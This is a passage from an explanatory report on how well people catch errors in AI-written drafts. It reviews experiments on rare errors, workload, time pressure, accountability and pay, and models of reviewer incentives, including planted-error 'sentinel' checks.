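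This is a strong test because the cancers were the same, although the clinic may have differed in other ways, such as interruptions. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) lists similar findings for airport security officers and for drivers watching for hazards, and describes the effect as stubborn. However, some misses in laboratory experiments may be slips, because people caught some of their own mistakes when experimenters let them correct their last response.

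How often people think targets appear seems to matter, as well as how often they actually do. Epping and Caplin (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, ran a field experiment on a platform where people label medical images. Blasts, a type of immature blood cell, always appeared in 20% of the images people had to label, but the researchers varied how often they appeared in the images that came with feedback. People missed fewer blasts when the feedback contained a balanced mix. This suggests that reviewers who only hear about drafts that turned out fine may miss more errors, even if the AI hasn't improved.

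It isn't known whether the effect extends to AI-written text. The experiments with physicians, tutors and programmers didn't vary how often the same errors occurred. In interviews with Dissanayake and colleagues, some programmers said they checked less after an agent had worked well for a while, but that could be a sensible response to a good record. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) borrows the idea of a low-prevalence effect and tests it on a language model, but its author declines to extend the result to people.

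Reviewing a draft may differ from searching an X-ray for several reasons. Someone searching an X-ray knows what type of object to look for, while an error in a draft can be anything from a wrong date to a missing warning. A reader also has to understand the text to use it, and may notice a mistake without looking for one. But a bored reader has little reason to stop when a paragraph is fluent.

Even if the effect applies, people can miss a larger share of errors but fewer errors in total. In Wolfe's experiment, people missed 3.5 targets per 100 images when half of the images had one, and 0.3 per 100 when only 1% did.

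The number of approved errors rises only if the miss rate grows by a larger factor than the AI's error rate shrinks. Reviewers who already miss a lot can't get much worse. The physicians missed two thirds of the errors in their drafts, so if the AI made half as many errors and the physicians stopped checking, fewer errors would still reach patients. A reviewer who misses only 10% would let more errors through than before if that rate rose above 20%. Complacency is therefore a greater risk among careful reviewers, unless the errors that remain in a better AI's drafts are also the most harmful.

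## Separating automation bias from workload and time pressure

A reviewer who approves a faulty AI draft may have trusted the AI too much or had too little time to check it. To separate the two causes, researchers can give reviewers the same errors with and without a wrong AI draft, each under a light and a heavy load. Here are invented miss rates for such an experiment:

| Miss rate | Light load | Heavy load | Effect of load |
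|---|---|---|---|
| No AI draft | 10% | 20% | +10 points |
| Wrong AI draft | 30% | 40% | +10 points |
| Effect of the draft | +20 points | +20 points | |

The wrong draft adds 20 percentage points to the miss rate at either load, and the heavy load adds 10 with or without the draft. Overloaded reviewers with a wrong draft miss 40% of the errors. Of those 40 points, 20 come from automation bias, 10 come from workload, and 10 would occur even with a light load and no draft. An employer who hires enough people to lighten the load can therefore expect the miss rate to fall only to 30%.

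The causes can also strengthen each other. Suppose overloaded reviewers with a wrong draft miss 60% of the errors instead of 40%. The draft then adds 20 points under a light load and 40 under a heavy one. The difference between these two effects is called the *interaction*:

interaction = (wrong draft − no draft, heavy load) − (wrong draft − no draft, light load)

The interaction here is 20 points. It can't be attributed to the draft or the load alone, because removing either one eliminates it. Lightening the load would cut the miss rate by 30 points and removing the draft would cut it by 40, but doing both would cut it by only 50.

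An interaction can also mean that a heavier workload does more harm without the AI than with it. Someone who approves AI drafts unread will miss every error whether they have five drafts or fifty, so a heavier workload can only make them miss more errors when they work without the AI.

Whether the draft and workload interact depends partly on whether the draft's effect is measured in percentage points or as a ratio. In the table, the draft adds the same number of points to the miss rate at both loads, but this triples the rate under a light load and only doubles it under a heavy one. Points are usually more useful to an employer because they show how many more faulty drafts get through.

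Interactions are also hard to detect. With 100 independent reviews in each of the four conditions, the margin of error would be about 8 points for the draft's average effect but about 16 for the interaction, so an interaction of 10 points could easily go undetected.

### Complacency and competing tasks

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) tested whether people monitor automation less well when they have other work to do. Forty people used a flight simulator for four half-hour sessions. They steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automated system watched for malfunctions, and they had to notice any it missed. The share of malfunctions the system caught stayed constant, either high or low, for some participants and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others.

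After about 20 minutes, people whose system had constant reliability were much worse at noticing its failures than people whose system varied in reliability. When monitoring was their only task, people noticed failures very efficiently, and varying the reliability made no difference.

In this experiment, complacency therefore depended on workload. This makes sense because a person with three tasks has to choose where to look, and has little reason to watch a system that always behaves the same way. A person with nothing else to do can watch the system without neglecting another task.

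However, people who catch nearly every failure have little room to do better, so an easy monitoring task could hide a small effect of constant reliability. The experiment also compared two patterns of reliability, so its main result concerns complacency, not the total effect of automation. Noticing a malfunction on a display also takes much less work than checking an AI-written analysis against its sources.

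### More drugs to check and an interruption

The prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues comes closest to the invented example, because it tested both faulty alerts and no alerts under different amounts of work. A simple case had three drugs to prescribe and three other facts that might matter, such as an allergy or a test result. A complex case had eight drugs and nine other facts. In a third version, students working on a simple case were interrupted while viewing drug information and had to calculate a dose from three facts that they had to find and remember.

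Every case contained one unsafe drug, so students had an error to find whether or not they had alerts.

| Unsafe drugs missed | No alerts | Faulty alerts | Effect of faulty alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple case | 45.8% | 79.2% | +33.3 points |
| Simple case with interruption | 54.8% | 79.3% | +24.5 points |
| Complex case | 48.3% | 75.0% | +26.7 points |

The faulty alerts increased the share of unsafe drugs that students missed far more than the extra work did. Students missed 75% of the unsafe drugs in complex cases with faulty alerts, compared with about 46% in simple cases without alerts. Faulty alerts alone added 33 percentage points and complexity alone added 2.5, but together they added about 7 points less than the sum of the two. Neither the complexity nor the interruption had a statistically significant effect on how many unsafe drugs students missed.

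This doesn't rule out a sizeable interaction. A rough calculation that treats the four groups of answers as independent gives a 95% confidence interval from −23 to 10 points. Faulty alerts could therefore have done considerably less harm in complex cases, or somewhat more. (Each student worked under all the conditions, so an analysis of individual students would probably be more precise.)

The interruption result is harder to interpret because the interruption appeared only while students were viewing drug information, and the researchers excluded students who never triggered it. This removed 36 of the 120 students from the cases without alerts, but only four from those with faulty alerts. The students who remained in the cases without alerts may therefore have been unusually careful.

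Complexity did increase false alarms. Without alerts, students withheld a safe drug in 12.5% of complex cases and 3.3% of simple ones. The extra work seems to have made them reject more good prescriptions but not miss more bad ones.

The complex cases may not have changed the miss rate because students could take longer over them. The median time rose from 2 minutes 45 seconds for a simple case to 5 minutes 25 seconds for a complex one, so the time per drug fell only fairly mildly, from 55 seconds to about 41. A hospital doctor with a queue of patients might not have the extra time. Lyell and colleagues suggest instead that the complex cases may not have been hard enough, but students did find them more mentally demanding, according to *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (2019), a later analysis of the same experiment.

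In the later analysis, students were less likely to open the drug reference that would have revealed the error when they had faulty alerts than when they had no alerts. Case complexity made no detectable difference to whether they opened it. But among students who used the references, those with complex cases spent a smaller share of their time consulting them (19.5% vs. 33.6%).

When the alerts were faulty, 46% of students missed the unsafe drug despite opening the reference that identified it, compared with 35% when there were no alerts.

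In another analysis of the experiment, the researchers tested whether mental overload had caused the automation bias. They found that students who missed errors had experienced lower mental load than those who caught them. Finding an error may itself make a case feel harder, so this doesn't prove that the students who missed errors were making less effort. But their lower load is the opposite of what one would expect if they were overwhelmed.

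### Ten seconds to judge an image

Unlike the students, the pathology experts studied by Rosbach and colleagues couldn't always take longer when they needed to. For half of the 20 images, a countdown gave them ten seconds to estimate the percentage of tumour cells. They worked both with and without the AI, so the experiment has all four combinations of AI and time pressure.

| Average distance from the true percentage | No countdown | Countdown | Effect of countdown |
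|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 13.6 points | 15.3 points | +1.7 points |
| With AI | 11.7 points | 12.2 points | +0.5 points |

The AI improved accuracy overall. The countdown seems to have done less harm when experts had the AI (0.5 points, versus 1.7 without it), but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.46). This table also can't show the effect of wrong advice, because the AI was a working system that was highly accurate on about half of the images.

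Rosbach and colleagues measured the harm from wrong advice using a threshold of 25% tumour cells, the minimum for one kind of DNA test. They counted the cases in which an expert's first estimate was on the correct side of the threshold, but the AI's estimate and the expert's second estimate were both on the wrong side. The 7% rate of automation bias is based on these cases.

Counting reversals doesn't measure how large the resulting errors are. Suppose an image has 20% tumour cells, an expert first estimates 22%, and the AI then suggests 60%. Whether the expert moves to 26% or to 55%, it counts as one reversal, but the error is 6 points in the first case and 35 in the second.

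Experts made 19 reversals in each set of 280 estimates, with and without the countdown. The average error in those cases was 19.4 points without the countdown and 27.8 with it. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure made automation bias more severe but no more frequent.

Both parts of that conclusion are uncertain. With only 19 reversals in each condition, a rough 95% confidence interval for the difference in severity runs from −4 to 21 points, so time pressure may not have affected severity. It could also have raised or lowered the rate of reversals by about four percentage points, more than half the 7% rate.

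The AI may not have caused all of the reversals, either. An expert who estimates the same image twice will often give different numbers, which can fall on opposite sides of the threshold by chance. To find out how often this happens, the researchers would have needed some experts to repeat the task without the AI.

There is better evidence that experts gave the AI's estimate more weight under time pressure. In the statistical model, the weight of the AI's estimate rose from 0.41 to 0.48, while the weight of the expert's own first estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50. A second measure of reliance rose from 0.48 to 0.54, a statistically significant increase.

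The second measure has a flaw, however. It is calculated as

reliance = |final − first| ÷ (|final − AI| + |final − first|)

If an expert first says 40%, sees an AI estimate of 60% and ends up at 30%, the formula gives a reliance of 0.25, even though the expert moved away from the AI's estimate. Hurried estimates are probably more erratic, which could raise this score even if the AI has no more influence.

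Even if experts did rely on the AI more, that may have been sensible. A hurried expert is less accurate, so the AI's opinion should count for more. For two independent estimates, the best weight for the AI is

weight = (expert's typical error)² ÷ [(expert's typical error)² + (AI's typical error)²]

Suppose the AI's typical error is 13.6 points, the same as an expert's with no countdown. The best weight to give the AI is then 0.50 without the countdown and 0.56 with it. The weight experts actually gave the AI rose by about the same amount. The AI's real accuracy may have differed, and its errors may have overlapped with the experts', but the example shows that relying more on the AI under time pressure isn't necessarily a bias.

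A countdown is also an artificial form of time pressure. Rosbach and colleagues point out that pathologists usually feel rushed because they have many specimens to assess, not because each one has a timer. A pathologist with a long queue can spend five seconds on an easy image and use the time saved on a hard one, but a ten-second limit on every image prevents this.

Earlier research on time pressure is mixed. Rosbach and colleagues cite one experiment in which people relied more on automation when time was short and another in which they relied on it less.

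### The cost of saying no

A reviewer may also approve a bad draft because rejecting it would create more work. A physician can send an AI-drafted reply with one click but has to write another if they reject it. Reviewers can face this extra work even when they have few drafts to check and no deadline.

In the experiment that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2026, *Bias in the Loop*) tested the effect of such a burden on 2,784 people recruited online. Participants saw ten tables from companies' reports on their greenhouse gas emissions, each with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, and judged whether the figure was correct. The researchers had chosen the figures by hand and modelled the wrong ones on real mistakes by language models.

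The researchers randomly varied three things:

- whether the AI's first three figures were all correct or all wrong
- whether participants who flagged a figure as wrong also had to enter the correct one
- whether the most accurate 10% of participants would receive a bonus of £0.75

They scored participants on the other seven tables, where four of the AI's figures were wrong and three were correct.

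"Workload" can mean the volume of work, the time available or the extra work of rejecting a draft. This experiment varied only the extra work of rejecting. Everyone had ten tables, and the researchers didn't compare time limits. The requirement to enter a correct figure added work only for people who rejected a draft.

When participants had to enter the correct figure, they flagged fewer figures as wrong. They accepted more of the AI's wrong figures but rejected fewer of its correct ones. Beck and colleagues report in the 2025 preprint that overall accuracy was slightly higher with the requirement (68% versus 66%). The requirement made no significant difference to accuracy after they adjusted for participants' characteristics and how long participants took.

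The requirement therefore seems to have made people more reluctant to object without making them worse at telling right from wrong.

A simple calculation shows why extra work could have this effect. Let p be the probability, in the reviewer's opinion, that a draft is wrong. Let r be the extra time it takes to reject the draft, and c the time that the reviewer will personally lose if a wrong draft gets through. Rejecting the draft is worthwhile for the reviewer only if

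p > r ÷ c

Suppose a reviewer loses an hour for each error they miss. If rejecting a draft takes one extra minute, they should reject it whenever the chance of an error is above 1.7%. If rejecting it takes 15 minutes, that threshold rises to 25%. A reviewer who thinks there is a 20% chance that the draft is wrong would then approve it, even after reading it carefully and noticing the problem. The error still gets through, but this isn't rubber-stamping, because the reviewer did check.

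The extra work of rejecting a draft can also discourage people from checking it at all, because they have less to gain from finding an error. In Lijo's model, checking is worthwhile only while the chance of a remaining error is above κ ÷ (c − R). If finding an error takes five minutes on average (κ) and missing one takes up an hour of the reviewer's time (c), increasing the repair time (R) from 10 to 40 minutes raises this threshold from 10% to 25%.

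Overall accuracy can hide the harm when most drafts are good. In the table's invented example, 50 of 1,000 drafts are wrong. The reviewer's ability to tell good drafts from bad ones is about the same in both columns (d′ = 1.1).

| | Rejecting is easy | Rejecting takes effort |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate | 40% | 48% |
| False-alarm rate | 20% | 15% |
| Wrong drafts approved | 20 | 24 |
| Good drafts rejected | 190 | about 142 |
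| Correct decisions | 79% | 83% |

The reviewer makes more correct decisions when rejecting takes effort, but also approves four more wrong drafts. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Rejecting a good meeting summary wastes a few minutes, while approving a wrong dose could kill someone.

In one table in Beck's experiment, the AI's figure for the company BlackBerry was correct, but recognising this required understanding two ways of accounting for emissions from electricity. Only 21% of participants judged it correctly. A rule that makes people reluctant to object will improve their accuracy on a table like this, even if they understand it no better.

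Participants caught most of the simple errors. They found 82% of misspelt or invented numbers and about 77% of numbers taken from the wrong year or category. But they caught only 31% of the errors that required them to understand the rules for reporting emissions. A lighter workload would probably not have helped them catch many more of these, since they had no special training in the subject.

The effect of the extra step probably has little to do with AI. Beck and colleagues note that it matches a well-established finding from survey research that people give certain answers less often when those answers lead to follow-up questions. That finding doesn't involve AI, so the effect is better classified as a workload effect than as automation bias. The experiment can't confirm this directly, because it had no condition without AI suggestions and none in which the same suggestions came from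 a person.

Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than the extra step did. Participants who were more sceptical of AI and automation caught more wrong figures and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. This suggests that trust matters even in a task with objective answers. But the researchers couldn't randomise attitudes, and only 1,230 participants had completed the attitude survey, which took place a week before the task. The bonus made no meaningful difference.

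Beck and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, having one group of people judge the AI's output and another correct whatever the first group flags. The judges would then have no reason to approve a bad draft to avoid correcting it. This arrangement would probably increase false alarms, and somebody would have to pay the second group. It also suits figures in a table better than a medical reply, where the physician who notices the problem is often the best person to fix it.

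### Why the experiments disagree

In the flight simulator, complacency disappeared when people had only one task. But having a single task did not protect students in the prescribing experiment. Even on simple cases without interruptions, the share of errors they missed was 33 percentage points higher with faulty alerts than with no alerts.

The difference may come from how hard it was to check the automation. People in the flight simulator could see a malfunction on a display, while the students had to open a reference, read about a drug and compare it with the patient's details. Lyell and colleagues suggest that automation bias depends on this difficulty. If so, people can be tempted to rely on a machine even when they have only one task, provided checking is laborious enough. Checking most AI drafts is more like checking the prescriptions than reading the display, because a fluent paragraph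 gives no visible sign that a fact is wrong.

Another experiment that Lyell and colleagues cite supports this explanation. People monitoring a system did worse when they had to compare raw numbers with memorised limits than when they watched gauges with the danger zones marked. In an experiment with general practitioners, however, harder cases made the doctors less accurate when they had no advice but did not affect how often they followed wrong advice. Evidently, a task can become harder without the advice becoming harder to check.

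The experiments also had mixed results on whether a heavier load makes people rely more on automation. Competing tasks increased reliance in the flight simulator, and the countdown appears to have increased it among the pathology experts, but more complex cases did not increase it among the students. This is possibly because the students could take longer, while someone who is flying a plane or has ten seconds to answer must neglect part of the work. If so, a reviewer with 50 drafts and no deadline may check as well as one with five, but a reviewer who must finish all 50 by the end of the day may not. None of the experiments tested this directly.

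A third disagreement is about the effect of experience with the system. In the flight simulator, people responded differently depending on whether the system's reliability stayed the same or changed. In Beck's experiment, it made no meaningful difference whether the AI's first three figures were all right or all wrong. But participants spent an average of 71 seconds on each of the first three tables, or less than four minutes in total, while complacency in the simulator took about 20 minutes to appear. Beck's participants may also not have noticed that the early figures were wrong.

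Of the four experiments, only the one on prescribing measured how both wrong output and a heavier workload affected the same kind of error, with a comparison group that had no automation. In its results, the faulty alerts accounted for nearly all of the additional misses. This is evidence against overwork as the cause of automation bias, but the participants were medical students prescribing for fictional patients without a pressing deadline.

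It is also unclear how far these results apply to prose, because the participants were checking displays, alerts and numbers. Some recent studies look more directly at language models and workload. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) looks at how much time people have and when they can use the model, though using a model to think through a problem is different from approving a finished draft.

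*Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026) is closer to ordinary review. It tests whether the length of an AI's answer, one possible source of load, affects how well people check it. Twenty-four people judged 15 GPT-5 answers to reasoning questions. Seven of the answers had an error planted in the conclusion, with the reasoning before it left intact. Participants didn't have to solve the questions themselves, so the experiment can't show how many they would have got wrong without the AI's answer.

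To find out why the physicians in Biro's experiment missed two thirds of the errors, researchers could give some physicians 18 messages and others 60 to answer in the same time. Half of each group would receive the faulty drafts, and the rest would write their own replies.

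## Whether responsibility and pay make reviewers check more

Rules that require a person to sign off on AI work are based on the assumption that the person has a reason to check it. Reviewers may be asked to explain their decision, be expected to take care as professionals, be paid for accuracy, or risk a lawsuit or the loss of their licence if they make a mistake. These motives differ in how quickly and reliably they affect a careless reviewer, so evidence about one may not apply to another. Telling reviewers what they got wrong could also improve their checking, even without any reward or threat.

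*Check the box!*, a study of AI in personnel selection, distinguishes responsibility, the duty to do a task, from accountability, the obligation to explain and justify the result. People may feel less responsible when they share a task with a machine, as they do when they share one with colleagues. A sign-off rule is meant to prevent this by naming one person who must answer for the outcome.

### Having to explain a decision

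Much of the early research on accountability and automation used simulated flying. Skitka describes the basic task in *Automation*, a report for NASA. Eighty students steered with a joystick, followed their position on a map and watched gauges. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended what to do. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave wrong instructions on six others. These students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges were always right.

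Students with the aid missed 41% of the unannounced events, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. Students with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong instructions, although the other instruments showed that these were wrong. They still responded correctly to more events overall (89 of 100, versus 84).

In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested whether accountability reduces such errors. Their participants, also students, were held accountable for different things. Those who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer omission and commission errors. Accountability for speed did not have this benefit. A physician whose manager asks only how many messages they answered is accountable for speed, even if the sign-off rule had another purpose.

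*Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure* (Wilkins, 2019) found only one other published experiment on accountability and automation. In that experiment, *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* (Shah and Bliss, 2017), 52 students did a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students who were not accountable made more errors with the less reliable aid, but accountable students did not.

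In both experiments, according to Wilkins, a researcher was present and acted as an authority figure. Most reviewers work without one, so Wilkins had 40 people play a simulation game with no authority figure present. Half expected an interview afterwards, and the other half believed nobody was collecting data. The groups differed significantly on three of 11 measures, all about how people played and scored. They did not differ significantly on the measure meant to capture accountability, which was how prepared people felt to justify their decisions. With 11 measures, one or two significant differences could easily arise by chance, and the three found here were closely related.

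Unlike the students, professional pilots did not perform significantly differently when they were made accountable. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) had pilots of highly automated aircraft fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed, and made some of them accountable. Perhaps the pilots had already felt accountable for years, so a researcher's questions added little.

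A later, more encouraging analysis of the same data found that pilots who reported feeling accountable for their performance were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors. But this feeling was not randomly assigned, and conscientious pilots may both check more and feel more accountable. Mosier and colleagues also found that pilots tended to remember warning signs that had never appeared. A reviewer who signs a statement that they checked a draft may therefore sincerely but wrongly believe it.

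Accountability can also make people's decisions worse. Wilkins cites a review of experiments that did not involve automation. It found that accountability usually helped most when people knew in advance they would have to answer to someone but did not know who. Reviewers at work generally know who will judge them. In *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla warn that people who anticipate what a third party wants may make poorer decisions. For instance, a junior lawyer whose boss is enthusiastic about an AI tool may find it safer to approve its draft than to object.

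### Pay and feedback on reasoning puzzles

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested the effects of pay and feedback on people using a chatbot that was often wrong. Their three experiments used puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs five.

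In the first experiment, 359 people each answered seven puzzles. About a third worked alone, and the rest could consult GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong one to others, with a short explanation either way.

People without the chatbot answered 45.8% of the puzzles correctly. Those with access answered 71.0% correctly when it was accurate and 31.5% when it was faulty. They consulted it on just over half of the puzzles, and when it gave a wrong answer, they followed it 80% of the time. Access also raised their average confidence from 65% to 77%, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

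Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. The 80% overstates the chatbot's harm because people were already inclined to give the same wrong answer. Measured against people who had no chatbot, the automation bias was about 14 percentage points.

Time pressure made people worse at the puzzles but not noticeably more likely to follow wrong advice. In the second experiment, some of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. Without AI, accuracy was 46.9% with unlimited time and 32.6% with the 30-second limit. People who consulted the chatbot and got a wrong answer followed it about equally often with the limit (72.3%) and without it (74.6%). In an analysis that pooled all three experiments, time pressure reduced accuracy by 13.5 points without AI and by 11.3 points with a faulty AI.

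In the third experiment, 450 people recruited online used the same chatbot. About half received $0.20 and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they were right. The rest received neither bonuses nor feedback. Everyone answered one puzzle without the chatbot.

| | No bonus or feedback | Bonus and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without AI | 42.4% | 64.2% |
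| Correct when the AI was right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Rejected wrong advice after consulting the AI | 20.0% | 42.3% |

The bonus and feedback more than doubled the rate at which people rejected wrong advice. People also followed right advice slightly more often (92.2% versus 87.6%), so they had not just come to distrust all advice. People who consulted the chatbot still accepted most of its wrong answers.

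The results give no sign that the bonus and feedback reduced automation bias. They improved accuracy by about 22 points when people worked without AI but by only 15 when the AI was wrong, so automation bias was 11.7 points without them and 18.7 points with them. This 7-point increase could be due to chance, as a rough 95% confidence interval runs from −3 to 17 points. People may have rejected more wrong answers mainly because they had worked harder on the puzzles and knew the right answers.

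The experiment also can't separate the effects of money and feedback, because the same people received both. Other experiments provide some evidence that feedback matters more. A bonus made no meaningful difference in the experiment with emissions reports, while the programmers who worked with a coding agent caught more silent defects after seeing their first results. This evidence is inconclusive, because the bonus was small and the programmers had also had practice.

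Immediate feedback is also hard to provide at work. The researchers knew the answer to each puzzle, but an employer who knew which drafts were wrong would not need a reviewer. A lawyer may not learn that a citation was false until the other side looks it up, and a physician may never learn that a patient followed bad advice.

### Paying people to work independently

An employer could instead pay reviewers for doing their own work. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, begin with a simple model of why someone might accept an AI's answer even when they could do better alone. A rational person accepts it if

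AI's chance of being right ≥ own chance − effort ÷ (reward + penalty)

If a correct answer earns six pence, a wrong one costs nothing, and working out the answer takes effort worth a penny, the last term is 1 ÷ 6, or about 17 percentage points. Someone who would be right 80% of the time alone should then accept the answer of any AI that is right at least 63% of the time. As in Dell'Acqua's model, this doesn't require misplaced trust in the AI.

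Holstein and colleagues tested two bonuses that rewarded people for classifying images themselves instead of accepting an AI's answer. They recruited 180 people online and gave them five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted images. Participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence for each image, then either accepted the answer or classified the image themselves. One group earned £0.06 for each correct answer. A second earned £0.03, plus another £0.03 if they had classified the image themselves. A third earned £0.03, plus £0.06 if they had classified the image themselves when the AI had low confidence. The maximum payout was the same for all three groups.

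| | No bonus | Bonus on every image | Bonus when the AI was unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer outright | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Chose to work independently but gave the AI's answer | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |
| Correct overall | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Correct on images where people usually beat the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Images completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

Both bonuses greatly reduced how often people accepted the AI's answer outright, but overall accuracy hardly changed. Many people who had the bonus on every image chose to work independently and then entered the answer the AI had just shown them. Some of these matches must have been honest, because a person who classifies an image correctly will often agree with the AI. But participants also admitted to copying the AI's answer for the money.

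The targeted bonus looks more promising, but its gain of about seven points on the images where people usually beat the AI could be due to chance. Holstein and colleagues report this gain, and the one-point gain overall, as highly significant, but their own effect sizes suggest otherwise. The overall gain is 0.09 standard deviations. With 60 people in each group, a difference that small would ordinarily give a t-statistic of about 0.5, not the published 5.04, and significance requires about 2. The same calculation gives about 1.4 for the seven-point gain. The researchers gave more weight to participants whose results were more precise, which apparently inflated the effective sample size. The fall in outright acceptance is large enough to remain significant under the ordinary calculation.

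People offered the targeted bonus also reported a higher mental load and completed fewer images. The bonus depends on the AI's confidence being a good guide to its accuracy, because someone who questioned a confident but wrong answer would earn no bonus for it.

### The contracting paradox

The most obvious contract pays reviewers when the finished work is right. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School found that this contract becomes more expensive as the AI improves, which they call the human–AI contracting paradox. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* explains that modern AI tools tend to fail rarely but unpredictably, and that the people who oversee them become harder to motivate as the tools become more reliable.

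A short derivation shows why. Let p be the error prevalence, k the cost to the reviewer of checking a draft, and g the gain in detection, meaning the extra share of errors that the reviewer catches by checking. The employer pays a bonus, b, whenever the final output is right, and can't observe whether the reviewer checked. If a reviewer who doesn't check catches nothing, their expected payoff is

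without checking: b × (1 − p)

with checking: b × (1 − p + p × g) − k

Checking is worthwhile for the reviewer only if the second amount is at least as large as the first, so

b ≥ k ÷ (p × g)

Suppose a check costs the reviewer $2 worth of effort and catches 80% of errors:

| Drafts with an error | Chance that a check corrects the output | Bonus needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | $25 |
| 1% | 0.8% | $250 |
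| 0.1% | 0.08% | $2,500 |

The bonus has to be large because the reviewer would usually receive it without checking. With an AI that is wrong 1% of the time, a reviewer who approves everything unread still collects the bonus on 99% of drafts. Checking raises that to 99.8%, so the bonus must be large enough to make a gain of 0.8 percentage points worth the effort.

An employer may therefore lose money by getting reviewers to check drafts, even when a check is worth much more than the effort it takes. If an error costs the employer $1,000, checking saves an average of $8 per draft for $2 of effort. But the employer would have to pay the reviewer almost $250 per draft to make them check, so it would do better to leave the drafts unchecked.

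*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) extends this result to more complicated contracts, such as paying only for a perfect month, or verifying a random sample of the finished drafts and paying for the correct ones. Random spot checks don't solve the problem because most of the sampled drafts were right before the reviewer saw them.

Yin and colleagues proved that any contract based only on whether outputs are right eventually becomes unaffordable as the AI's error rate, p, approaches zero, though possibly much more slowly than in the table. If a contract pays in proportion to the number of correct outputs, the minimum expected payment grows in line with 1 ÷ p, so it rises tenfold when the error rate falls from 10% to 1%. For more complicated contracts, they could prove only that the payment grows at least in line with the logarithm of 1 ÷ p if the reviewer is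 indifferent to risk. That lower limit only doubles over the same range, so a more complicated contract might cost far less than a simple bonus.

### Paying for planted errors

The remedy that Yin and colleagues propose is to plant errors in a known share of the drafts and pay a bonus for each one that the reviewer corrects. They call these drafts sentinel tasks. If s is the share of drafts with a planted error, the bonus that makes checking worthwhile is

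b = k ÷ (s × g)

The formula no longer includes the AI's own error rate. If the employer plants errors in 5% of drafts, the $2 check requires a bonus of $50. The reviewer earns it on 4% of drafts (5% × 80%), so the bonus costs an average of $2 per draft, equal to the value of the effort. These figures are the same whether the AI is wrong in 10% of its other drafts or in 0.1%.

The result assumes that reviewers know how often errors are planted and how likely a check is to find one, and that they respond rationally to the bonus. It also assumes that they decide how hard to look before they can tell whether a draft contains a planted error. If planted errors are easy to recognise, a reviewer can find them with a quick scan and ignore the rest of the draft. Yin and colleagues suggest altering the AI's output in realistic ways or reusing its past mistakes. Past mistakes look more natural, but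 only those that somebody caught can be reused, which excludes errors that reviewers never notice.

The model also assumes that a reviewer who makes the maximum effort finds every error. This is doubtful for mistakes that AI systems make naturally, since dermatologists and tutors often got the same questions wrong as the AI, even when they worked alone.

The model also leaves out false alarms. A reviewer who can only answer yes or no could reverse every AI answer and collect the bonus for every planted error without reading anything. The employer would therefore also have to penalise wrong changes to good drafts, which requires knowing that those drafts were good.

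### When a licence or a job is at stake

The paradox also depends on the assumption that pay can't be negative. If the employer could fine the reviewer $250 for each error that got through, the reviewer would have the same incentive to check as with a $250 bonus. With an AI that is wrong 1% of the time, a reviewer who checks every draft would miss an error in one draft in 500, so the employer would rarely impose the fine, and it would average only 50 cents per draft.

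Legal liability and the possible loss of a licence resemble the fine more than the bonus, so the contracting paradox doesn't show that they fail when AI is accurate. But they depend on someone discovering the error and tracing it to the reviewer. If that happens to only one error in ten, the fine has to be $2,500 to have the same effect. Reviewers may also underestimate a penalty they have never seen anyone suffer, or protect themselves by rejecting good drafts.

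None of the experiments on accountability, pay or feedback exposed participants to such a penalty. Most were students or people recruited online, who stood to lose some pride or a few dollars. The pilots were professionals, but in a simulator they could not crash a plane or lose their jobs over a missed warning. The experiments were also short, and Wilkins notes that nobody knows how long the effects of accountability last. A student who expects an interview in an hour may behave differently from a physician who has signed thousands of replies without hearing a complaint.

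Field evidence shows that professional duty does not guarantee careful checking. In the mammogram experiment, radiologists missed more cancers in the clinic than in the test session, so any extra care they took with real patients did not make up for the rarity of cancer there.

Lawyers have more to lose personally, because a judge can fine them and a professional body can discipline them for a false filing. Even so, hundreds of US court cases over AI-invented material have involved attorneys. Some may have thought a penalty too unlikely to worry about, and others may have trusted the AI so much that they saw no need to check. The court records also can't show how many other lawyers looked up every citation because they feared a penalty.

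## Human review of AI-written code in public repositories

Researchers can use public code repositories to count how often anyone reviewed AI-written code before a project accepted it, whereas court records contain only the false filings that somebody caught.

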